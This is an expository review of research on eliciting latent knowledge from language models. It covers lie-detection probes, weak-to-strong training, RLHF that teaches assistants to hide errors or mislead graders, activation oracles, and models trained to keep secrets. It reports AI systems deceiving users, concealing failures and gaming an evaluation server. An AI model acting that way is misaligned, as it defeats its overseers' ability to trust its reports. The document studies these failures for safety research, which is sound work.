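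In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies requested by a prompt with lies learned in training. For the second kind, they made 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden property. One acts on the belief that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings in her French sentences, but if she asks, it denies having any information about her gender. Its written reasoning, which the probes didn't use, shows that it intends to deny this.

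One of the two probes was trained on unfinished statements of fact, which the team took from an existing dataset and placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive. For the other, which the team designed, they ask the model "did you lie?" after its answer, and the probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". For both probes, an answer counts as a lie if its score is above a cutoff, which the team set so that 1% of ordinary conversations would be flagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

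| | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| First probe, balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| First probe, AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe, balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| "Did you lie?" probe, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies is close to chance, but its AUROC is well above chance. The probe still tends to score lies higher than honest answers, so part of the problem is that the cutoff set on ordinary conversations no longer separates the two. A developer who has no known lies from the model has no good way to adjust that cutoff. Cutoffs are easy to get wrong even in simpler conditions. When Cooney and colleagues repeated a study that had reported catching at least 96% of lies, they found a mistake in the code that set the cutoff. Correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

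The two probes also failed for different reasons. When the team produced the lies about gender with a prompt instead of training, the first probe did about as badly as before, so it apparently couldn't detect this sort of lie. The other probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline. The trained models learned from examples that a prompted model had written, so they may still resemble prompted models more than a model that learned to lie on its own would.

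Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models, which gives some support to the idea that better models have clearer internal concepts. But on one of the stronger models, the best detector that didn't read the model's written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such tools can contribute to an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

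Simply asking a model whether its own statements are true is still hard to beat. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model classifying its own statements as true or false reached an average AUROC of 0.82. They also tested alternatives, including truth probes, and the best method, which used a model with extra training in honesty, reached 0.88.

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead with statements that aren't false. Even a perfect falsehood detector would miss this kind of deception. This matters less for ELK than for monitoring conversations, because the owner of the vault doesn't need to judge the AI's choice of words as long as a probe can determine whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

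### Training models without labels

After the criticism of CCS, label-free methods returned in a different form. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes internal coherence maximization, which trains the model instead of reading its activations. The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and for which the model assigns each label a high probability given all the other labelled examples. It then trains the model on these labels.

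On standard tests, this method matched or beat training on human labels. It also worked at commercial scale, where a version of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant trained without human labels learned faster during reinforcement learning than one trained on Anthropic's human labels. Their average scores were comparable, but the version trained without human labels was better at conversation and safety and worse at mathematics and programming.

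So a model's judgment of which answers belong together can replace a lot of human work. But the objective again rewards coherence, and a human simulator's labels are also coherent, because a language model should easily be able to predict what people would say about one question from what they said about the others. The method succeeds if truth is the most natural way for the model to sort the examples, which is plausible for most of the standard test tasks.

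Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, chose tasks for which it is less so. They tested CCS, principal component analysis and a method related to internal coherence maximization that needs less compute. In that method, a model labels examples repeatedly, using its last set of labels as a guide to the next.

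In one task, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. In another task, the prompt asked whether statements by politicians were factually correct. With nearly every method, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. The methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent in the model, and Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that could be more prominent than truth.

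The methods made a different kind of error on questions without a right answer. The team mixed political opinions with the mathematics problems, hoping for confident scores on the mathematics and intermediate scores on the opinions. Some methods separated correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. An owner who relied on such a method couldn't tell whether the predictor had worked out an answer.

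Label-free methods also need examples of both safe and dangerous behaviour, and dangerous behaviour is rare. Canavan and colleagues trained these methods on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested whether they could detect malicious ones. None of the methods trained on these sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. In real use, nobody would have the correct answers to check the results, so a failure like this could go unnoticed until it caused serious damage. The best result came from a probe trained without any commands, on labelled statements that one number is larger than another. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

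## What models learn from fallible or easy labels (2023 to 2026)

The 2021 argument is that a reporter trained on human labels could learn to copy human mistakes. It gives no estimate of how often gradient descent produces such a reporter. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by training models on labels that they knew were sometimes wrong, or that covered only easy cases.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

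At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the fallible human with a small language model. (This is the Burns who developed contrast-consistent search, with a different team.) The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task. Then have it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
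3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, which stands for everything the large model can do on the task.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

The share of the accuracy gap that a student recovers is 0 if it copies its teacher perfectly and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one test with photographs, the teacher classified 56.6% correctly and the student 64.2%. With correct labels the student reached 74.9%, so it recovered $7.6/18.3 \approx 0.42$ of the gap. A less capable student recovered a larger share, $4.1/7.1 \approx 0.58$, even though it was less accurate, at 60.7%, because it reached only 63.7% with correct labels.

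The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, with teachers as weak as GPT-2.

| Task | Share recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | A reward for confidence, which raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
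| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added 10 to 20 points |

The reward for confidence reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. This helps if the student's most confident prediction is the truth, but makes things worse if it is what a person would say. The label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested have the same weakness.

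Burns and colleagues measured how much the students copied the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher is right 70% of the time, for example, a student that is always right agrees with it on 70% of the questions, so agreement above 70% means the student has copied some mistakes. Agreement was consistently high, often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

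Longer training made the copying worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the share recovered on the language questions, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was 72% accurate on the original model's activations. After the model had trained on the teacher's flawed labels, the same kind of probe was 78% accurate. A model trained fully on correct labels reached 82%. So training on flawed labels can make the right answer easier to read from a model's activations, even if the model's output repeats some of the flaws. But a developer would still need correct labels to train the probe.

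### Which mistakes does a student copy?

A student model can avoid learning random mistakes because no rule predicts them. If someone flips 30% of the labels at random, the best rule the student can learn is the true one, which matches the other 70%. But if the labels are wrong on exactly the longest 30% of questions, the rule "tell the truth, but reverse it for long questions" matches every label.

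Burns and colleagues compared these cases by giving students equally accurate labels with different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the students did much better than their labels. When the students could reproduce the teacher's rule exactly, they hardly improved on the teacher. When the researchers added random mistakes to these reproducible labels, the students removed most of the random mistakes but kept the teacher's own, and finished close to the teacher's original score.

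They also made copying trivial by adding the teacher's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The average share recovered on the language questions fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the reward for confidence, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. This test is the closest to the human simulator, though it makes copying easier than in the vault example, where a reporter would have to work out what people think. A language model learns from human writing, so it should find people's mistakes much easier to predict than GPT-4 found those of a smaller model. Burns and colleagues give this as one of two main reasons their results may be too optimistic. The other is that the models had probably seen human answers to similar questions before the experiment began.

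Later work with small models found the same split. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models that learned arithmetic from a mixture of correct and false examples. When the mistakes were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct answer 59% of the probability. When all the mistakes followed one false rule, models of four sizes gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%, so none of them preferred the truth. (The false answers were slightly shorter, which explains about half of the shortfall from 50%.)

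With two false rules instead of one, the smallest model ranked the correct answer above a given false one 79.1% of the time, but the false answers together still had about half the probability. The correct answer became the most likely single answer because the false rules gave different answers and split the remaining probability between them.

These experiments support both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of the 2021 argument. Students often do better than their labels, even though they are trained only to match them, which is evidence against the view that a model learns every mistake it sees. But they do better mainly where the mistakes are random or hard to predict, and mistakes about a hidden theft are neither. Everyone who watches the same doctored footage draws the same wrong conclusion, so adding raters doesn't cancel out the mistakes. Friedl and colleagues' 2026 theorem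 is about learnable mistakes of this kind.

Theorists have since studied how a student can beat a teacher that it only learns to imitate. In most of their explanations, something stops the student from imitating the teacher completely:

- Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed two simple image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, and too much training can then undo the gain.
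- *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a student with exactly the teacher's capacity that trains until it fits every label. It can still win, because a limited number of examples leaves it no room to reproduce the teacher exactly.
- Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found conditions in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error then cuts the student's to a quarter. They also found conditions in which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

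*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that, in practice, the student should not train for too long and the teacher must already be good. All these networks are far simpler than a language model. Still, if students improve on their teachers because they imitate them badly, the improvement may shrink as models get better at imitation.

The most striking recent score is hard to interpret because, as with early stopping, it depended on having correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week on four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models on a chat task. Agents running Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. But according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains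 vanished in production. Anthropic says that the agents also gamed the task in ways it had not anticipated. The agents had access to an evaluation server, and calculating the share recovered requires correct answers, so they chose methods with help that wouldn't be available where nobody knows the answers.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The baseline method from 2021 avoids bad labels by leaving out every case that people might get wrong, and early experiments with it were promising. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that models trained on easy questions recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. The benefit seemed to decline when the gap in difficulty was large enough.

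*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes a similar test with competition mathematics. The researchers had solutions only for problems at the three easier levels and tested on the two harder ones. Models that judge solutions transferred better than models that write them. That is mildly encouraging for ELK, since a reporter also judges a situation that something else has produced. But in chess, Burns and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles improved a model's average score without helping on the hardest puzzles, where the model sometimes did slightly worse than before.

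Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty more finely. They took the recorded answers of thousands of language models to six sets of questions and estimated an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\beta$ for each question, so that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten groups by difficulty, using a scale on which a model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. When the difficulty gap was wide, training sometimes left a model worse than it had been without it.

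Earlier studies may have overestimated how well training on easy questions transfers to hard ones. They often measured difficulty by human standards, such as school grade, which turned out to have little to do with how hard a question is for a model. A "hard" test could therefore contain many questions that were easy for the model.

That criticism is fair if the aim is to teach models difficult skills, but in ELK an easy question is one that people can label reliably. A question that no person can answer may still be trivial for the predictor. The human measures of difficulty are therefore closer to the original problem than they look, and the newer result is weaker evidence against the baseline method than it first seems.

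A more serious limitation of all these studies is that the researchers could score the hard questions only because people already knew the answers. A model that says what an expert would say therefore gets a perfect score, as does one that says what Alice would say in the quirky models, because Alice is always right.

Canavan and colleagues combined labelled easy questions with a consistency requirement on unlabelled hard ones. They hoped the hard questions would bring out the concepts relevant to them, and the easy labels would rule out the wrong concepts. The combination sometimes did better than either method alone, but it didn't reliably overcome distractions such as a character's opinion.

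### Graders who see only part of what happened

A small language model makes mistakes because its abilities are limited, but even capable people may misjudge the vault's plans because they see only the footage. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and training favours the behaviour they would rate more highly.

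Their central example is an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains no sign of the failure, just as if the assistant had never tried to install anything.

In a version with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 6 points to the user, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user doesn't know there is something to fix. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log shows nothing, the user thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure and a 50% chance that the assistant never tried, so the user values an empty log at −2.5.

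| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value to the user's eye |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Skips the job | 0 | −2.5 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though the user is already suspicious of silent logs. In this example, training stops favoring hiding only when the user is more than 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The user's 50% estimate also becomes wrong during training, because an assistant that always hides errors leaves a silent log only when it has failed. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the user reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves, but they call that case unrealistic.

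A user who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem. In the second example from Lang and colleagues, the user prefers a short log but doubts that a silent one means success, so the assistant learns to fill the log with detail to prove that it did the work. They call this overjustification and the first problem deceptive inflation.

They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the feedback leads training to the wrong behaviour, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. Let $J$ be the real average value of a way of behaving and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value that the human sees in it. The difference is

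$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-,$$

where $E^+$ is how much the human overestimates on average and $E^-$ is how much they underestimate. The trained behaviour has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best behaviour but a lower $J$, so the difference must be larger for it. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. In the software example, the difference grows from 0 to 1.25, and all of it is overestimation. The proof doesn't depend on the AI having any intention to deceive.

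Developers might correct for this if they knew what the user believes on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulations. Ordinary training selected the wrong behaviour in all four. Corrected training selected the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

The correction can fail even with unlimited feedback. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to discard errors, so we can't infer from the ratings how the user values each case. The correction also requires an accurate account of people's beliefs, which would be very hard to write down for anything as complicated as the vault. Lang and colleagues suggest that letting people ask the AI what happened would help, and they recognise that this amounts to solving ELK.

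### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on real graders. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and one to write programs. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

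The rewards were ordinary. For the passages, one reward was based on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on public votes on chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

| | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
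|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Passages, reward from public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its programs became more tangled and harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless.

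When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore caused the damage.

This is strong evidence that training can exploit what graders miss, at least when they are short of time. It is weaker evidence about latent knowledge, because a small model can learn to argue persuasively without having a better answer in its activations. Wen and colleagues trained a probe to detect the wrong programs, and it did little better than chance, although a similar probe had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model organism that writes flawed code when it sees a trigger. Either the new model's activations didn't contain the information that its programs were wrong, or they did and the probe missed it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it shows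 that success in detecting a planted flaw may not carry over to one that ordinary training produces.

### Telling the model how good its grader is

Developers who can't remove a grader's flaws might tell the model about them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the grader to every training example. When people later use the model, the description is of a better grader than any in training. The hope is that the model will have learned to fit its answers to the description and will know enough to work out what a very good grader would reward. Harris and colleagues present this as a way to draw on latent knowledge.

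In their simpler experiment, a model is given a one-digit sum with a user's answer and is asked whether the answer is right. A number $s$ describes how easily the grader is swayed. When the user is wrong, the model gets 1 point for saying so and $s$ points for agreeing. During training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and each prompt stated its value as a percentage. In the final test, the prompt described a grader with $s = 0$.

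Agreement with wrong answers fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training and 47.6% when the descriptions were shuffled. Overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% after ordinary training. But three of the nine runs failed to improve, and the model kept agreeing with users much as it had before any of this training.

The reward rule makes the success less surprising. A grader with $s = 0.7$, like any grader with $s$ below 1, gives a higher reward for the right answer than for agreement. If the values of $s$ were evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong user and correcting them each earned 1 point on average, so a model that couldn't see $s$ gained nothing by favoring either. A model that could see $s$ only had to continue a pattern from the stricter graders in its training. There is no such pattern for hidden thefts from the vault, because even the strictest human grader would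 reward the wrong answer.

The second test is closer to that situation, since none of the training data came from a good source. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles written from four slanted points of view, each with a matching description, and then asked it for unbiased writing. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without the descriptions. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%, although it refused more requests. The descriptions recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in the slanted training. Another AI model, closely related to the one that wrote the articles, did the scoring, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication.

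The answer to a one-digit sum that would satisfy a perfect grader is simply the right answer. But when no expert can settle a question, the model could take "an answer that would satisfy a perfect grader" to mean either the truth as the model understands it or what the most careful human expert would conclude. This is the original choice between the direct translator, which reports the first, and the human simulator, which reports the second.

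## Language models trained to describe activations (2024 to 2026)

Christiano and colleagues wanted a reporter that could answer any plain question about the vault. A linear probe can't do this because it detects only a single fact, so researchers began to train language models, which can be asked questions, as reporters. They insert one model's activations into another model's input and ask about them in ordinary English.

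Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, introduced this task and a way to train for it. They compare their method to teaching a language model to answer questions about photographs, but with activations instead of photographs. For the training data, another model wrote 16,732 questions and answers about conversations in which an assistant follows instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. The reader receives activations from the conversation and must answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples it gets only activations from after the instructions, so that it can't simply read the instructions back.

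Pan and colleagues put placeholder tokens in the reader's prompt and replaced the activations at those tokens with activations from layer 15 of the target model. The target model is the model under study and corresponds to the predictor.

A year later, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on far more varied data. They add the target's activations to the reader's own instead of overwriting them, because overwriting made the numbers grow too large during training. If $h$ is the reader's list at a placeholder and $v$ is an activation from the target, the new list is

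$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of $h$. The target supplies only a direction, which the formula rescales to the length of $h$. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 200)$, then $h' = (3, 9)$. The rest of the prompt gives the number of the layer that $v$ came from and the question.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and training adds a small set of new weights. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds.

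| Training task | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, from Pan and colleagues | What is the assistant's tone? | A model that knew the instructions |
| Seven yes-or-no tasks | Is this statement true? | Labels in existing datasets |
| Neighbouring text | Which ten tokens came just before? | The text itself |

About 60% of the examples are of the last kind, which needs no labels and can use any text. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. All the training activations came from ordinary models, but the main tests used models that concealed information.

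### Models that keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 model organisms to play a version of the board game Taboo. Each model hints at one secret word, such as "smile", but never says it or confirms a correct guess. The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

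The table shows how often each method found a model's word in at least one of ten attempts. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into a next-token prediction. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into a large number of features, many of which match recognisable concepts.

| Method | Uses activations | Success |
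|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | No | 0% |
| Elaborate trick prompts | No | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply with words like "My secret word is", after some play | No | 70% |
| Asking another model to guess from the hints | No | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | Yes | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | Yes | 55% |

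Anyone can guess the word from good hints, so the 95% shows little about how to find knowledge that a model conceals. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds two other kinds of secret. One model gives advice that fits the user's gender but denies knowing it. Another follows instructions in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and never reveals what they are. A smaller model then acts as an auditor and guesses the secret from the output of one of the methods.

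When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the best methods were starting the model's reply for it and having it write the user's next message, neither of which uses activations. These revealed the gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time. Methods that read activations helped less, probably because a model doesn't need to use the secret to refuse to answer, so the secret may be missing from its activations. Almost nothing worked on the secret word. An earlier draft reported much better results for reading activations on that task, but its models had been trained only on the game, which left unrealistically strong traces of the word. For the final version, the training data also included ten times as much unrelated conversation.

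Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the final version, using one question for each secret. They had written two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On the coded instructions it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best method without activations on two of the three secrets.

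The methods that don't use activations wouldn't work on the SmartVault, because they need a language model that can finish a sentence and the vault's predictor produces only video. A method that reads activations could still work there. But the secrets in these tests are an ordinary English noun, a gender and a short instruction, all of which the model can already express in words, so the tests don't show whether such a method can translate a concept that people lack.

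### Reading or guessing?

Activations contain much of the text that produced them. A reader could therefore reconstruct the text and answer from its own general knowledge, without using anything the target model had inferred. In the vault example, such a reader would reconstruct the footage and report what a viewer would conclude, which makes it a human simulator.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that the usual tests can't show whether a reader model learns anything from the target model's activations beyond the text the target was given. In one test, the target reads the name of a country and the reader has to name its currency. Across six such tasks, a reader of the kind Pan and colleagues built averaged 0.64 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary copy of Llama given only the text also averaged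 0.64. When the test was repeated with Ministral, the text-only copy averaged 0.68 and the reader 0.61.

They then made a test in which the text doesn't contain the answer. They trained target models on biographies of invented people, ran them on questions that gave only a person's name, and asked the reader for facts such as the person's country.

| What the target had learned | Reader's accuracy on countries |
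|---|---|
| Facts that fit the stereotype of each name | 72% |
| The same facts, shuffled among the people | 3% |
| Invented people with invented facts | 0% |

With the shuffled facts, the reader's answers mostly reflected stereotypes about a person with that name, and matched them better than they matched what the target had learned.

In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the reader, but not the target, on the invented facts. A faithful reader should have scored zero, since the target had learned nothing about these people. The reader still gave the invented answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. Each kind had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains part of this, but the higher scores suggest that the reader was using what it had learned in its own training.

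Oracles can get some facts from activations rather than by guessing. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with shuffled facts and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. These oracles had never seen the biographies, so the improvement must come from the activations. The scores may be low partly because the facts were hard to find in the activations. In a related test by Li and colleagues, a probe trained directly on the target's activations reached only 18% to 38%.

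An oracle can therefore read facts that aren't in the text, but its training doesn't require it to report what the target believes. In the table of training tasks, the right answer always comes from a text or from someone who could see one. An oracle can answer most of these examples correctly by reconstructing the text and giving the answer a sensible person would give.

The true-or-false questions show the problem most clearly. Suppose the target wrongly believes a statement that the dataset labels false. An honest report of that belief would be "true", which training would penalise. Training also penalises the honest report when the dataset is wrong and the target is right. In both cases, training favours a reader that answers from the text over one that translates the target's beliefs, for the same reason that the glare on the glass case favoured the human simulator.

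The hidden instructions are a better test because the reader sometimes gets no activations from the part of the conversation that contains them. But the right answers still come from a model that was given the instructions. To get the right answers about the vault in the same way, someone would have to know about each hidden theft, and even a trusted operator knows only about thefts that people can devise.

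### Oracles that stopped naming a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a particular model's activations to improve its performance on that model can make the oracle worse at reporting what the developer wants to know.

They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained several oracles on the questions that Karvonen and colleagues had used. One oracle learned from the original model's activations, and the others learned from the activations of the secret-keeping models. The table shows how well each kind of oracle identified the hidden word when the secret-keeping model had been trained only on conversations in which it gives hints about its word.

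| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training an oracle on any secret-keeping model made it somewhat worse at reporting hidden words, and worse still at reporting the particular word that model hid. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the opposite.

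A linear probe on a late layer of the oracle could still identify the word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word recovered more than when they removed them from other layers. So the word was present in the oracle's activations, but its later layers kept it out of the answer. The probe result is a little weaker than it looks, because the probe may partly be detecting which secret-keeper the activations came from. Bersia and Gaintseva give this warning about similar probes on the secret-keepers themselves.

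Their setup suggests why training would produce a calculation that suppresses the word, though they don't identify that calculation. The secret word leaves a trace in the activations throughout training, but the training questions are about other things, so the word is almost never part of a right answer. An oracle that learns to ignore the trace therefore makes fewer mistakes. If this explanation is correct, the same could happen with a vault reporter whose training answers never mention some kind of tampering, even if the predictor represents that tampering in every scene.

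The drop to 35% was the largest in any setting. Every oracle did worse on secret-keepers that had also learned to refuse attempts to extract the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller. The 94% also comes from models trained without any unrelated conversation, a condition that Cywiński and colleagues had found unrealistically easy for methods that use activations.

### Does an oracle know when it is wrong?

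Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess and are not trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using four oracles and 20 secret words. The oracles named the right word between 17% and 65% of the time.

Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. In one example with the secret word "blue", the oracle reported 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. One of the four oracles reported higher confidence, on average, when its answer was wrong.

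Repeating the question worked better. If an oracle answers 20 times with some randomness and gives the same word 15 times, its confidence in that word is 75%. In the "blue" example, this method gave the right answer a confidence of 75% and the wrong one 10%. The best method was to give the oracle the 20 possible words and calculate the probability it assigned to each. This separated right from wrong answers most clearly, and it more than doubled one oracle's accuracy, partly because it excluded vague replies such as "secret".

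This is encouraging for plain questions, since "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" has few possible answers. But agreement between repeated answers shows only that the oracle is consistent. If a perfect photograph covered the lens, a human simulator would report the diamond safe all 20 times. Torrielli and colleagues could check whether 75% meant right three times in four because they knew every secret word. The vault's owner can't make the same check without a list of hidden thefts.

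### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Researchers at Anthropic have since tried to train a reader without right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, both of which begin as copies of the target. The verbalizer $V$ takes a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ in words. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

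$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h),$$

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to describe what a language model must be thinking about at the end of a passage. A penalty during the main training also helps keep the text readable.

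The verbalizer therefore first learns to imitate one model's guesses about another model's thoughts, which are based only on the text. The main training can then correct these guesses because it uses the activations themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

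### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian or another language to messages entirely in English. In one case, the descriptions presented the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began. The user's mention of vodka does not seem to have caused this, since the references to Russian appeared before that word and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. This is the most convincing case because the researchers could check their suspicion independently by looking at the training data.

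In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of how its internal features affected the answer supported this.

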